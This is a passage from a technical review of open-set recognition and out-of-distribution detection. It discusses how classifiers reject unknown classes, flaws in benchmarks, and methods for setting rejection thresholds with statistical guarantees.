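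This close link is less surprising than it would be for a trained classifier, because naming and rejecting statues are almost the same task here. Both require photographs of one statue to be more similar to each other than to photographs of its lookalikes. The encoders also had no training on the known statues that could have made them worse at rejecting others. Naming and rejection both got worse when Kargın withheld every photograph by the person who had taken the one being tested. DINOv2's accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 81.8% on the photographs that could still be tested, and the AUROC of its similarity score was 79.8, compared with 89.6 in the main test.

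*Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks* (Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) also links higher accuracy to better rejection, but less convincingly. The researchers identified 21 people from the positions of their finger joints, treating each person in turn as unknown. An ensemble of decision trees had a closed-set accuracy of 99.5% and an AUROC of 95.7. Two neural networks, one of them using OpenMax, had accuracies of about 95% and AUROCs of about 81. However, the researchers trained each classifier on the known people and then tested it on the complete dataset, so the known test samples appear to include training samples. Tree ensembles can come close to memorising those samples, which would raise both their accuracy and their AUROC. The researchers also cite Su and colleagues' argument that biometric systems with strong closed-set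 performance do not necessarily reject unknown people well, because ordinary training does not aim for rejection.

Weak classification and weak rejection also occurred together in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*. The researchers left out one of the four known seizure types at a time and trained a network to recognise the other three. Its accuracy on new patients ranged from 55% to 74%, depending on the omitted type. For the rare seizure types that served as unknowns, the best of seven rejection scores had an average AUROC of 66, and softmax probability had 55. Accuracy was lowest when they left out tonic-clonic seizures, and every rejection score was then close to guessing, with AUROCs between 48 and 55.

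The researchers conclude that a moderately accurate classifier limits what any rejection score can achieve, but their data cannot separate the effect of the classifier's accuracy from the difficulty of the task. Some tests included only three to five patients for a seizure type. The scores may also partly reflect unfamiliar patients rather than unfamiliar seizure types. With generalised non-specific seizures held out, one score had an AUROC of 60 for patients new to the network but only 51 for patients whose other seizures it had trained on.

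*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) provides a partial counterexample from encrypted internet traffic. The system classified connections by the size, direction and timing of their packets, and rejected those that were too far from every known class. At the same acceptance rate for known traffic, it let through 34% of unknown applications, compared with 61% for a softmax threshold. Removing all the training terms meant to organise the feature space by distance improved rejection further. The farther apart the known classes were, the worse the system tended to be at rejecting unknown ones (correlation −0.88).

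However, separation is different from accuracy. Once a network labels every horse correctly, pushing the horses farther from the cats can't raise its accuracy. It may also discard useful features, as may making classes too compact. Sharma and colleagues also found that accuracy can be misleading. On one dataset, their network's average F-measure over the known classes was 0.992 when connections from the same recording could appear in both training and test data, and 0.567 when they could not. A classifier that gets the higher figure by recognising the recording has not learned much about the classes, so there is little reason to expect it to reject new ones better.

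## Is open-set recognition the same problem as out-of-distribution detection?

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually both aim to reject inputs from classes the classifier wasn't trained on. Researchers use many of the same rejection scores for both, including softmax probability and the highest logit. But the two fields developed separately and test these scores differently.

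An open-set test usually splits the classes of a single dataset, such as CIFAR-10, into known and unknown, so the images in both groups have a similar size, sharpness and framing. An out-of-distribution test trains the network on every class in the dataset and takes the unknown images from elsewhere. For example, a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes might have to reject house numbers or close-ups of textures.

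In their survey, Yang and colleagues list two further differences. Open-set researchers traditionally avoid extra training data because they want guarantees about open space risk, whereas OOD researchers often train on images from outside the known classes. OOD detection also covers a wider range of tasks and methods, including some methods that don't classify the known inputs. These differences don't always hold in practice. Dhamija and colleagues, for example, trained their open-set digit classifier with letters as background.

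### One problem or two?

The survey concludes that both fields address the same problem, detecting new classes, but traditionally test their methods differently. Yang and colleagues agree in their OpenOOD project, calling the evaluation protocol the only difference. They ran 35 methods from several fields on the same benchmarks and divided the OOD test sets into near and far. Near sets contain new classes in a style similar to the training images, while far sets also look obviously different. Methods that did well on open-set tests usually did well on the near sets too.

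Their results also show how much the choice of test can matter. One method measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input to each class mean, which accounts for how the features vary together. With ImageNet as the known data, its AUROC was 94.0 on the far sets, compared with 86.2 for softmax probability. On the near sets, it scored 68.3 and softmax scored 69.3. On an open-set test with six known CIFAR-10 classes, it scored 42.9, which is worse than guessing. The OpenOOD team ran each method only once, but the differences between tests are too large to dismiss as noise.

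Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, argue for separating semantic shift (new classes) from covariate shift (known classes in an unfamiliar form), which OOD tests tend to mix.

### A bicycle by day and a car at night

Wang and colleagues define the two shifts with a model of how images arise. A hidden cause, z, determines both the image and a list of its attributes, such as colour, texture or the shape of a bird's beak. The semantic attributes, Y_S, are those that determine the class label. The covariate attributes, Y_C, can vary freely without changing the label. The definitions are then:

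- semantic shift: p_test(Y_S) ≠ p_train(Y_S)
- covariate shift: p_test(Y_C) ≠ p_train(Y_C)

Their example is a driving system that learned to recognise cars in daylight. A bicycle is a semantic shift because the system has no bicycle class. A car at night is a covariate shift because the system has a class for it but may recognise it less reliably, and a bicycle at night is both kinds of shift.

Earlier in the same paper, Wang and colleagues give a simpler definition of semantic shift that does not fit new classes. They define it as a change in the probability of each label given the image, while the distribution of images, P(X), stays the same. But if the training data contain no bicycles and the test data do, the distribution of images has changed. The definition fits cases where the same pictures get different labels, such as when a city reclassifies minivans from "car" to "van". Yang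 and colleagues point out in their survey that a change in the distribution of classes naturally changes the distribution of inputs too.

The definition based on attributes is better, but it also covers changes in the proportions of known classes, such as more trucks and fewer cars. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses a stricter definition that requires the new classes to have had zero probability in training.

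They also point out that the boundary between semantic and covariate shift depends on what the classifier has learned. A network trained to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then a new class according to the label list, but it could also count as an unfamiliar example of the animal category the network already knows. They call this a semantically grounded covariate shift and tried to leave such cases out of their test set.

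### From small benchmarks to ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested methods from both fields on both kinds of benchmark. They compared ordinary training, ARPL with confusing samples, and outlier exposure. Outlier exposure, which comes from OOD research, shows the network extra images from outside the known classes and trains it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images.

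The small OOD tests used all of CIFAR-10 as known data and six other datasets as unknown. The small open-set tests used the standard splits of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For the larger tests, Wang and colleagues measured semantic shift with the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which holds out related classes. They measured covariate shift with ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The table gives average AUROCs for methods that use the highest logit as the rejection score.

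| Training | Small OOD tests | Small open-set tests | Large tests, semantic shift | Large tests, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 90.3 | 84.1 | 77.3 |
| ARPL with confusing samples | 95.0 | 92.3 | 82.1 | 73.4 |
| Outlier exposure, 300,000 small web images | 98.6 | 93.6 | – | – |
| Outlier exposure, photographs of places | – | – | 81.0 | 71.2 |
| Outlier exposure, 15 million YFCC photographs | 97.5 | 88.6 | 74.2 | 73.1 |

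(For semantic shift, Wang and colleagues print averages of 80.8 and 71.1 for the two outlier sources, but the eight scores in each row average 81.0 and 74.2.)

On the small benchmarks, the three training methods ranked in the same order on both tasks, and outlier exposure with the small web images came first. Its averages barely changed with softmax probability as the score, at 98.6 and 93.2 on the two tasks. But its open-set advantage came entirely from the CIFAR tests. On TinyImageNet its AUROC was 80.2, slightly below the 81.3 for ordinary training.

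Some rejection scores performed less consistently across the two tasks. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, averaged 99.4 on the OOD tests after outlier exposure but only 60.6 on TinyImageNet. The highest logit and the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of e^(logit) over all known classes, were the most consistent. Both retain the overall level of the logits.

On the large tests, ordinary training had the highest average for both kinds of shift, but the result for semantic shift depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, outlier exposure with photographs of places did slightly better than ordinary training, with AUROCs of 82.4 against 80.3 on the Easy classes and 75.6 against 75.1 on the Hard ones. Outlier exposure did worse on birds, cars and aircraft, which make up six of the eight scores in the average. Photographs of kitchens or streets probably do little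 to help a bird classifier reject another species of bird.

### Why extra outliers help on some tests

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers. They measured the distance from each OOD test image's features to those of its nearest neighbours among the training outliers, and detection was better on test sets where these distances were shorter. Among the example images they examined, the nearest neighbours were training outliers on the small tests but often were not on the large tests, even with millions of training outliers available.

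The YFCC row in the table supports this explanation. On the small OOD tests, the YFCC photographs still raised the average from 94.4 to 97.5, but on the small open-set tests they lowered it from 90.3 to 88.6. Outliers can therefore help a network detect images from a different dataset without helping it reject new classes from the same one.

Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) had already found a similar effect in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, where they treated the two fields as one problem at different levels of difficulty. They trained networks on 500 ImageNet classes, with or without scenes from the Places dataset as background images, and used softmax probability as the score. The background images raised AUROC from 0.823 to 0.910 on other Places images, but only from 0.785 to 0.795 on the remaining ImageNet classes. The gap was wider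 when they swapped the datasets, with AUROC rising from 0.604 to 0.860 on ImageNet images but only from 0.589 to 0.600 on held-out Places classes.

Outlier exposure can do poorly even when the training outliers resemble the test outliers. The OpenOOD team used the TinyImageNet training set as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and included TinyImageNet test images in the near sets. Outlier exposure had an AUROC of 76.4 on the near sets, compared with 86.9 for an ordinary network with softmax probability. TinyImageNet includes some CIFAR-10 classes, so the training presumably taught the network to give low confidence to images it should have recognised. The team also notes that it had not tuned the method for this kind of data.

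In another exception, Wang and colleagues found no clear relation between distance and detection when they fine-tuned CLIP with YFCC photographs as outliers. They suggest this is because CLIP's original training data included the same photographs, so treating them as outliers damaged features that were already good.

### Does accuracy still help at this scale?

Wang and colleagues also report that more accurate networks were better at OOD detection on small datasets but worse on large ones. The result on large datasets conflicts with the earlier finding by Vaze and colleagues that accuracy and rejection improve together, although Vaze and Han worked on both papers. Wang and colleagues compared training methods, which can change a network's features in ways that accuracy does not capture.

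Even on small datasets, higher accuracy did not reliably mean better OOD detection. One ARPL network had an accuracy of 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and an average OOD AUROC of 90.2. Another, trained for longer with a different learning-rate schedule, had an accuracy of 91.0% but an AUROC of 95.0.

Other large-scale results don't show the inverse relation. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) compared many ImageNet networks on a carefully checked set of unknown classes. With softmax probability as the score, the false positive rate fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. When each network was given its best rejection score, this linear relation disappeared, and how the network had been pre-trained mattered more. Accuracy therefore seems useful mainly for predicting performance with scores that depend directly on the classifier's confidence.

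### Easy differences between datasets

A network can tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers by differences in colour, texture and sharpness, without detecting a new class. Wang and colleagues examined the strongest responses in successive stages of a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images from the other six classes produced much the same responses as known images in the early stages, which mostly detect edges and textures, and differed only in later stages. House numbers produced different responses even in the early stages. A rejection score that picks up such differences can do well on an out-of-distribution test but fail to reject a zebra photographed with the same camera as the training images of horses.

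*ImageNet-OOD* tests for this by keeping covariate shift small. Its 31,807 images show 637 new classes from the larger version of ImageNet, which researchers collected in the same way as the standard 1,000 classes. The team compared these images with ImageNet-R's artistic renditions of known classes, matching groups from the two sets by their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, as measured by a separate network. Recent detectors were better at flagging the renditions than the new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class, left the predicted label unchanged but lowered the photograph's rank by almost 40% under two recent scores.

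Across nine detection methods and 13 network designs, the newer methods were little better than softmax probability at detecting new classes. Their gains on earlier benchmarks came from how they scored images from known classes that the classifier mislabeled. Softmax probability tends to be low for these images, which lowers its AUROC because they belong to known classes, but is useful for catching errors. This helps explain why recent detectors can beat softmax at new-class detection but not at failure detection, where the aim is to reject any input the classifier gets wrong.

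A method can also do well on photographs and fail on much simpler inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a camera fault might produce. The Mahalanobis method was among the best on real photographs, yet with one network it accepted every black image as a known class. It failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. These failures are hard to reconcile with a single scale of difficulty, on which a method that rejects similar classes should easily reject a blank image.

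### Known classes in the unknown test set

Some test images that are supposed to show only unknown classes contain objects from known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet classifiers and left out the unclear cases. They counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 known classes, even in the background.

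| Test set | Images containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 41.6% |
| 360 classes from the OpenMax test | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the contamination comes from overlapping labels. "Rainbow lorikeet" is supposedly an unknown class in the Semantic Shift Benchmark, but "lorikeet" is a known one. In other cases the label is new but a known object appears in the picture. Images in the "striped" category of the Textures dataset often show zebras, one of ImageNet's known classes.

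Detectors look worse than they are when test images labeled unknown actually contain known classes. Suppose this is true of 570 out of 1,000 such images, and a perfect detector uses a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. It accepts about 540 of the 570 and rejects all 430 true unknowns, so its measured false positive rate is 54% even though the true rate is zero. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's apparent false positives contained a known object.

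Better networks are penalised most because they recognise more of these objects. In a photograph of a desert road, a vision transformer correctly identified a pole, which counted as a false acceptance. The weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence, and got credit for rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated Species images, the false positive rate fell by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis method and 25.6 points for softmax probability. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the Mahalanobis method's lead.

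Images of unknown classes in open-set tests can also contain objects from known classes. In the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the Easy ImageNet set contains more of these known objects than the Hard set, so the real difference in difficulty may be larger than Vaze and colleagues measured.

### Should a car at night be rejected?

A test of covariate-shift detection counts rejecting a picture of a car at night as a success, even if the rejection discards a correct label. The survey by Yang and colleagues calls covariate-shift detection controversial for this reason, and suggests that a system should reject only the inputs to which it cannot or should not generalise. For most image classifiers, that means new classes. A medical system might reasonably also reject scans that differ in any way from its training data.

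Wang and colleagues proposed outlier-aware accuracy to balance the two aims. At a given threshold, it is

(accepted inputs with the right label + rejected shifted inputs whose label would have been wrong) ÷ all inputs

Suppose a vehicle classifier trained on daytime pictures receives six pictures taken by day and four taken at night. It would label five of the daytime pictures and two of the night ones correctly. Three ways of using it compare as follows:

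| What the system rejects | Accepted with the right label | Night pictures rejected that would have the wrong label | Outlier-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| All night pictures | 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Only the two night pictures it would mislabel | 7 | 2 | 0.9 |

The second system separates day from night perfectly, so its scores could have an AUROC of 1, but by this measure it is no better than a system that never rejects. Rejecting the daytime picture that the classifier would mislabel does not improve a system's result on this measure, which is odd if the goal is to avoid errors.

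Wang and colleagues also average the measure over many thresholds. With softmax probability as the score, the average was 0.661 for ordinary training, 0.664 for ARPL and 0.623 for outlier exposure with YFCC photographs. For all three, softmax probability did slightly better than the highest logit, which had usually done better on AUROC. Like OSCR, the new measure considers whether the classifier's labels are correct.

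### How well detectors reject similar classes in 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from ImageNet's labelling errors. An earlier project had re-examined the 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators studied these images using image searches and AI-generated descriptions, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes and contained no known object. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Because the images come from the same collection as the known ones, there are few superficial differences that a detector could use to tell them apart.

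The table shows the share of unknown images that EVA02-L, the most accurate of eight ImageNet classifiers, accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. Each figure comes from the rejection score, out of 21, that did best on that test set, so it is somewhat optimistic.

| Unknown images | Accepted as known |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| Checked set by Bitterwolf and colleagues | 16.9% |
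| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The same classifier can therefore look nearly perfect on one test and fail most of the time on another. The best of the eight classifiers accepted 64.4% of the new images. Some models that match images to text did better when also given a list of similar classes to rule out, but none accepted fewer than 51%. With only 655 images, the margin of error is up to about 4 percentage points, far less than the gap between the new test and the others.

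More accurate classifiers still tended to reject more of the new images. ResNet-50, the least accurate of the eight, accepted 80.2% of them, and the three most accurate classifiers had the three lowest acceptance rates.

These images are harder than a random sample of new classes, because ImageNet's original labelling process had already got each one wrong. But detectors also fail on ordinary photographs of some new classes that resemble the training classes. In the tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, their best detector accepted 98% of photographs of the Galápagos fur seal, which classifiers often mistake for a sea lion. A similar network with "fur seal" among its training classes correctly identified 92% of them, so the photographs contain enough detail to tell the two animals apart.

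## How can a rejection threshold be set without examples of the unknown?

AUROC and OSCR summarise performance over many thresholds, but a working system needs a single one. Engineers usually choose it using only inputs from known classes. They run photographs of cats, dogs and horses through the classifier, sort the rejection scores, and set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the photographs. These must be held out from training, because training images tend to fit their classes unusually well.

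Setting the threshold to accept 95% of known inputs keeps wrongful rejections to about 5%, but it doesn't determine how many unknown inputs will be accepted. In *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024), Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a large ImageNet classifier with such a threshold. Using their own rejection score, the classifier accepted 21% of unknown plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection and 58% of the images in a set that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked to exclude known classes.

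The harm also depends on how common unknown inputs are. Suppose a system accepts 95% of known inputs and 30% of unknown ones:

| Share of inputs that are unknown | Accepted inputs that are unknown | Rejected inputs that are known |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 88% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 39% |
| 50% | 24% | 7% |

The classifier, the threshold and the AUROC are the same in every row. If unknown inputs are rare, false acceptances hardly matter, but a person reviewing the rejected pictures sees mostly ordinary cats, dogs and horses. If half the inputs are unknown, nearly a quarter of the accepted inputs are unknown and therefore have a wrong label. That figure excludes mistakes between known classes, such as horses labelled as dogs.

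### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that uses held-out examples to give error guarantees, makes the 5% exact. Suppose the system has 999 held-out known images and rejects any input that scores below the 50th lowest of them. A new known image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The system rejects it only if it falls in the bottom 50, which has a 5% chance of happening. This holds however poor the classifier is, but if its scores don't separate known from unknown images, the system will also reject only 5% of zebras.

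Many conformal classifiers return a set of labels instead of one. They test each known class separately and keep its label unless the input's score falls in the lowest 5% for that class. The set for a horse then contains "horse" about 95% of the time. An empty set suggests an unknown class, but if the classifier was never trained on zebras, a zebra's set may well contain "horse". The guarantee can't cover zebras because the correct label isn't among the known classes.

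A conformal method can allow for unseen classes by adding a "new class" label and estimating how often it will be needed. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of labelled examples whose class appears only once. If a biologist labels 1,000 organisms as they come out of the water, and 20 are each the only one of their species, the next organism has about a 2% chance of belonging to a new species. If the method is allowed a 5% error rate, it could leave "new class" out of its prediction sets, allowing 2% for errors on new species and 3% for errors on known ones. If new species made up more than 5% of the catch, it would have to include "new class" in at least some sets.

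The estimate measures how often new classes appear but not what they look like, so it gives no upper limit on the share of them that the system accepts. It also fails if researchers drop rare classes from the training data, as the seizure study did by requiring recordings from at least 12 people. No class then appears only once, so the estimate is zero.

### Why no rule works for every unknown class

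Suppose a system accepts a region of the feature space that contains 95% of horses. An unknown class could lie entirely inside that region, and the system would accept all of it. Shrinking the region only changes which unknown classes could do this. A system can rule out false acceptances for every possible class only by rejecting everything, so any useful guarantee needs an assumption about the unknown classes or data that contain them.

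In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when an algorithm can learn to reject unknown inputs from known examples alone. They call the task learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration.

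Researchers have proved that no algorithm can reliably learn the best rejection rule without examples of the unknown if known and unknown inputs may overlap freely. For example, suppose half the animals that pass the cameras at two sites are horses, and a tenth of the horses appear only as dark silhouettes. At the first site, all the unknown animals appear as silhouettes too. Rejecting silhouettes there would wrongly reject 5% of all inputs, but accepting them would mislabel 50%, so the system should reject them. At the second site, no unknown animal appears as a silhouette, so the system should accept them. The training photographs show only horses and are the same for both sites, so no algorithm can tell from them which rule to use, and more photographs of horses don't help.

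Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues showed that, for rules based on fully connected neural networks, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough training set would include nearly everything the known classes produce, and the network could reject the rest. Digital images are finite in number, but a colour image only 32 pixels square has about 10^7398 possible versions, so this is of little practical help. The results are more favourable if unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. Even so, Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

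*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of training examples needed depend on the particular data. Detection then becomes learnable in several cases that the stricter definition excludes, but it can remain unlearnable even when known and unknown data don't overlap.

An earlier result is more favorable because it relies on stronger assumptions. In *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021), Fang, Lu and colleagues proved that the gap between a trained open-set classifier and the best available one can shrink at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Four times as many examples roughly halve the gap, as in ordinary classification. The proof replaces the real unknown classes with an imaginary one spread evenly over the region where known classes do not occur.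 A classifier that rejects everything in that region also rejects any real unknown class there.

The proof assumes that classifiers of the chosen type can separate known from unknown inputs perfectly, which excludes cases like the silhouettes. To apply the proof, the researchers scatter artificial points through the feature space, estimate the density of known data around each point, and train the classifier to reject points where it is low. With hundreds of features, evenly scattered points would seldom land near the horses, where a zebra is likely to be.

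### Using unlabelled data that contain unknowns

Unlabelled inputs collected where the system will operate usually include some from unknown classes. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to set a threshold with such data. Its example is a survey of freshwater insects, in which biologists have labelled examples of the known species and a new, unlabelled sample that also contains other species. They can estimate the other species' share of that sample.

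If that share is α, then at any threshold

accepted share of the sample = (1 − α) × accepted share of known + α × accepted share of unknown

The biologists can measure every quantity here except the last, so they can solve for it:

accepted share of unknown = (accepted share of the sample − (1 − α) × accepted share of known) ÷ α

Suppose 10% of the sample is unknown, and a threshold accepts 95% of the labelled insects and 88.5% of the sample. The false acceptance rate is then (0.885 − 0.9 × 0.95) ÷ 0.1, or 30%. If a stricter threshold accepts 80% of the labelled insects and 72.5% of the sample, the rate is 5%. The threshold used is the most lenient one that keeps the estimated rate at or below the user's target.

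The estimate is uncertain because both measured shares come from limited samples. Liu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true false acceptance rate exceeds the target by no more than ε if the labelled set and the sample each contain more than

½ × ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1 ÷ ε)² × ((2 − α) ÷ α)²

examples. This is a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee. For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, each set needs about 7,900 examples if half the sample is unknown, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is. Rare unknowns are costly because the formula divides by α. With α at 10%, an error of one percentage point in the accepted share of the sample becomes an error of ten points in the false acceptance rate.

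In practice, the method can work with far fewer examples than the theorem requires. In a simulation with 10% unknown inputs and 10,000 examples in each set, it rejected 97.5% of the unknown inputs on average, against a target of 98%. The theorem requires about 862,000 examples to guarantee the rate that 95 of the 100 runs reached. But with 1% unknown inputs and only 100 examples, about one of which would be unknown, the method rejected 71%.

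The guarantee also holds if α is only an upper limit on the unknown share, provided that known inputs tend to score higher than unknown ones. But a loose limit means rejecting more known inputs. If the biologists allowed for 20% unknown insects instead of 10%, the estimated false acceptance rate at the stricter threshold in the example would be 42.5% instead of 5%. To meet the same target, they would need an even stricter threshold, which would reject many more known insects. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) found in experiments on six standard datasets that overestimating the share by at most one percentage point could raise the rejection rate for known inputs by as much as 25 points.

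The data alone can't determine the upper limit on the share of unknowns. A sample that seems to be 90% known species could also contain an unknown species that looks exactly like a known one, so any share of unknowns above 10% fits the data equally well. Existing methods can estimate the smallest share consistent with the data, but the guarantee requires an upper limit. A limit of 100% is always safe, but the system would then have to reject 95% of all inputs to meet a target of 5%.

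The method controls only false acceptance. When Liu and colleagues aimed to reject 95% of unknown inputs on the same six datasets, the share of known inputs rejected ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending on the dataset and the share of unknowns. The guarantee also assumes that future unknown inputs come from the same mixture of classes as those in the sample, although their share may change. It would not cover a new species that reaches the river next year, or an impostor trying to fool a face recognition system.

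### One threshold or one per class?

A single threshold can accept 95% of known inputs overall while accepting 99% of cats, 99% of dogs and only 87% of horses. *GHOST* reports that accuracy varies greatly between known classes as a system rejects more unknown inputs, and warns that this could be unfair to the classes that do worse. Separate thresholds for each class can equalise the acceptance rates, but in the plankton study they mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. A class whose images score low gets a low threshold, which unknown inputs can also pass more easily.

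Separate thresholds also need more data. If a class has 20 held-out images and its threshold is the lowest of their scores, the system should reject about 5% of new images from that class on average. But the true rate exceeds 10% if all 20 images lie in the top 90% of the class's scores, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In a system with 100 such classes, about 12 would therefore have rejection rates above 10%.

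### Tuning on stand-in unknown classes

Engineers can also tune the threshold on images of other classes that stand in for the unknown ones. If the same classes appear in the test, the result is too optimistic, as with OpenGAN's scores on the standard benchmarks. To avoid this, Cruz and colleagues measure operational open-set accuracy. For each threshold, they calculate

open-set accuracy = w × (share of known inputs accepted with the right label) + (1 − w) × (share of unknown inputs rejected)

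where w is the weight given to known inputs, usually their share of the data. They choose the threshold with the highest open-set accuracy on one set of known images and stand-ins, then apply it unchanged to new known images and different unknown classes.

They used the evaluation to test PostMax, their own rejection score for networks that have already been trained. PostMax divides the highest logit by the length of the feature vector, then converts the result to a probability using a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to correctly classified training images. The conversion keeps the scores in the same order, apart from possible ties at the extremes, so the division must account for nearly all of any improvement in ranking.

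Dividing by length helps because unknown images had longer feature vectors than known ones in the large ImageNet networks that Cruz and colleagues examined. Vaze and colleagues saw the opposite on CIFAR-10. For one ImageNet class, the vectors of 20 correctly labelled images averaged 3.48 in length. Unknown images that the network assigned to that class came from five sources, whose average lengths ranged from 5.26 to 5.92. *COSTARR* (2025) suggests that the lengths restore some information that the classifier otherwise ignores. Cruz and colleagues suggest multiplying by length instead for networks in which unknown images have shorter vectors, but finding out whether they are shorter or longer requires some unknown images.

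In the main test, the stand-ins came from the Hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. These are some of the operational accuracies for a vision transformer called Hiera:

| Unknown images in the test | Softmax probability | Highest logit | PostMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.815 | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| Checked set by Bitterwolf and colleagues | 0.739 | 0.707 | 0.740 |
| OpenImage-O | 0.814 | 0.745 | 0.864 |
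| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | 0.740 | 0.662 | 0.818 |

PostMax did best in every row, though its lead over softmax was negligible on the checked set. When the researchers instead tuned the threshold on the Easy classes and tested it on the Hard ones, softmax had the higher accuracy (0.673 against 0.634), even though PostMax still had the higher AUROC (0.77 against 0.73). PostMax ranked the images better but had a worse threshold, probably because the Easy classes made rejection look simpler than it was. The stand-ins may not be the only cause, because the tuning set had equal numbers of known and unknown images, while the test set had about five unknown images for each known one.

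The weight w can matter as much as the choice of stand-ins. With w at 0.5, average operational accuracy across the test sets was 0.76 for softmax and 0.79 for PostMax. With w at 0.17, which suits a user who mainly wants to reject unknown inputs, the averages were 0.53 and 0.66. Rejecting every image would also give an average of 0.53. The highest logit and another score had exactly the same average and spread as softmax, so the tuned thresholds for all three apparently rejected every image.

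### Which decisions should a person check?

Any threshold will produce some wrong decisions, and a person may have time to check only a few. Checking only the inputs closest to the threshold would miss confident false acceptances. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) propose MPRisk in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*. It ranks decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, without changing the threshold.

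Suppose Anna and Beth are enrolled in a face recognition system, which estimates a probability of 0.6 that a photograph shows Anna, 0.3 that it shows Beth and 0.1 that it shows a stranger. If the system accepts the photograph as Anna, the risk of error is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If it rejects the photograph, the risk is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

These probabilities depend on how common strangers are, and MPRisk uses an assumed share of half of all inputs. Suppose Anna is the only person enrolled, and a photograph fits her nine times as well as it fits a typical stranger. The probability that it shows a stranger is 10% if half of all visitors are strangers, 1.2% if a tenth are, and 50% if nine tenths are. Erlygin and colleagues state that earlier work found the approach robust to the assumed share. That is plausible for the ranking, since a different share moves all the probabilities in the same direction,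 but the probabilities themselves could be far off if the assumed share is wrong.

A blurred photograph of an enrolled person may match nobody enrolled, so the system rejects it with apparent certainty. To catch such cases, MPRisk treats strangers as a continuous range of possible identities instead of a single "unknown" class. A sharp photograph of a stranger fits only a narrow part of that range. MPRisk adds a penalty for rejecting photographs that fit much of it, as blurred ones do, but in most of the tests the penalty changed the results only slightly.

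The final score is a weighted sum of the penalty and the risks of false acceptance, false rejection and confusing two known classes. The researchers tuned the weights on separate data where they knew which decisions were wrong. They compared MPRisk with HolUE, an earlier method that measures how far an input shifts the probabilities from their starting values. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio at thresholds that accept 10% of unknown inputs. This ratio is 1 if the ranking puts all the errors first and 0 if it is no better than random order.

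| Data | HolUE | MPRisk, equal weights | MPRisk, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (IJB-C) | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Whales and dolphins | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Wikipedia topics (DBPedia) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Questions by topic (Yahoo Answers) | 0.77 | −0.15 | 0.66 |

The tuned version was clearly better than HolUE on five of nine datasets and clearly worse on one, Yahoo Answers, where nearly all the errors were false rejections. Tuning requires examples of each kind of error, including false acceptances, so the method still needs unknown inputs. Equal weights need no such examples, but with them the method's ranking on Yahoo Answers was worse than random.

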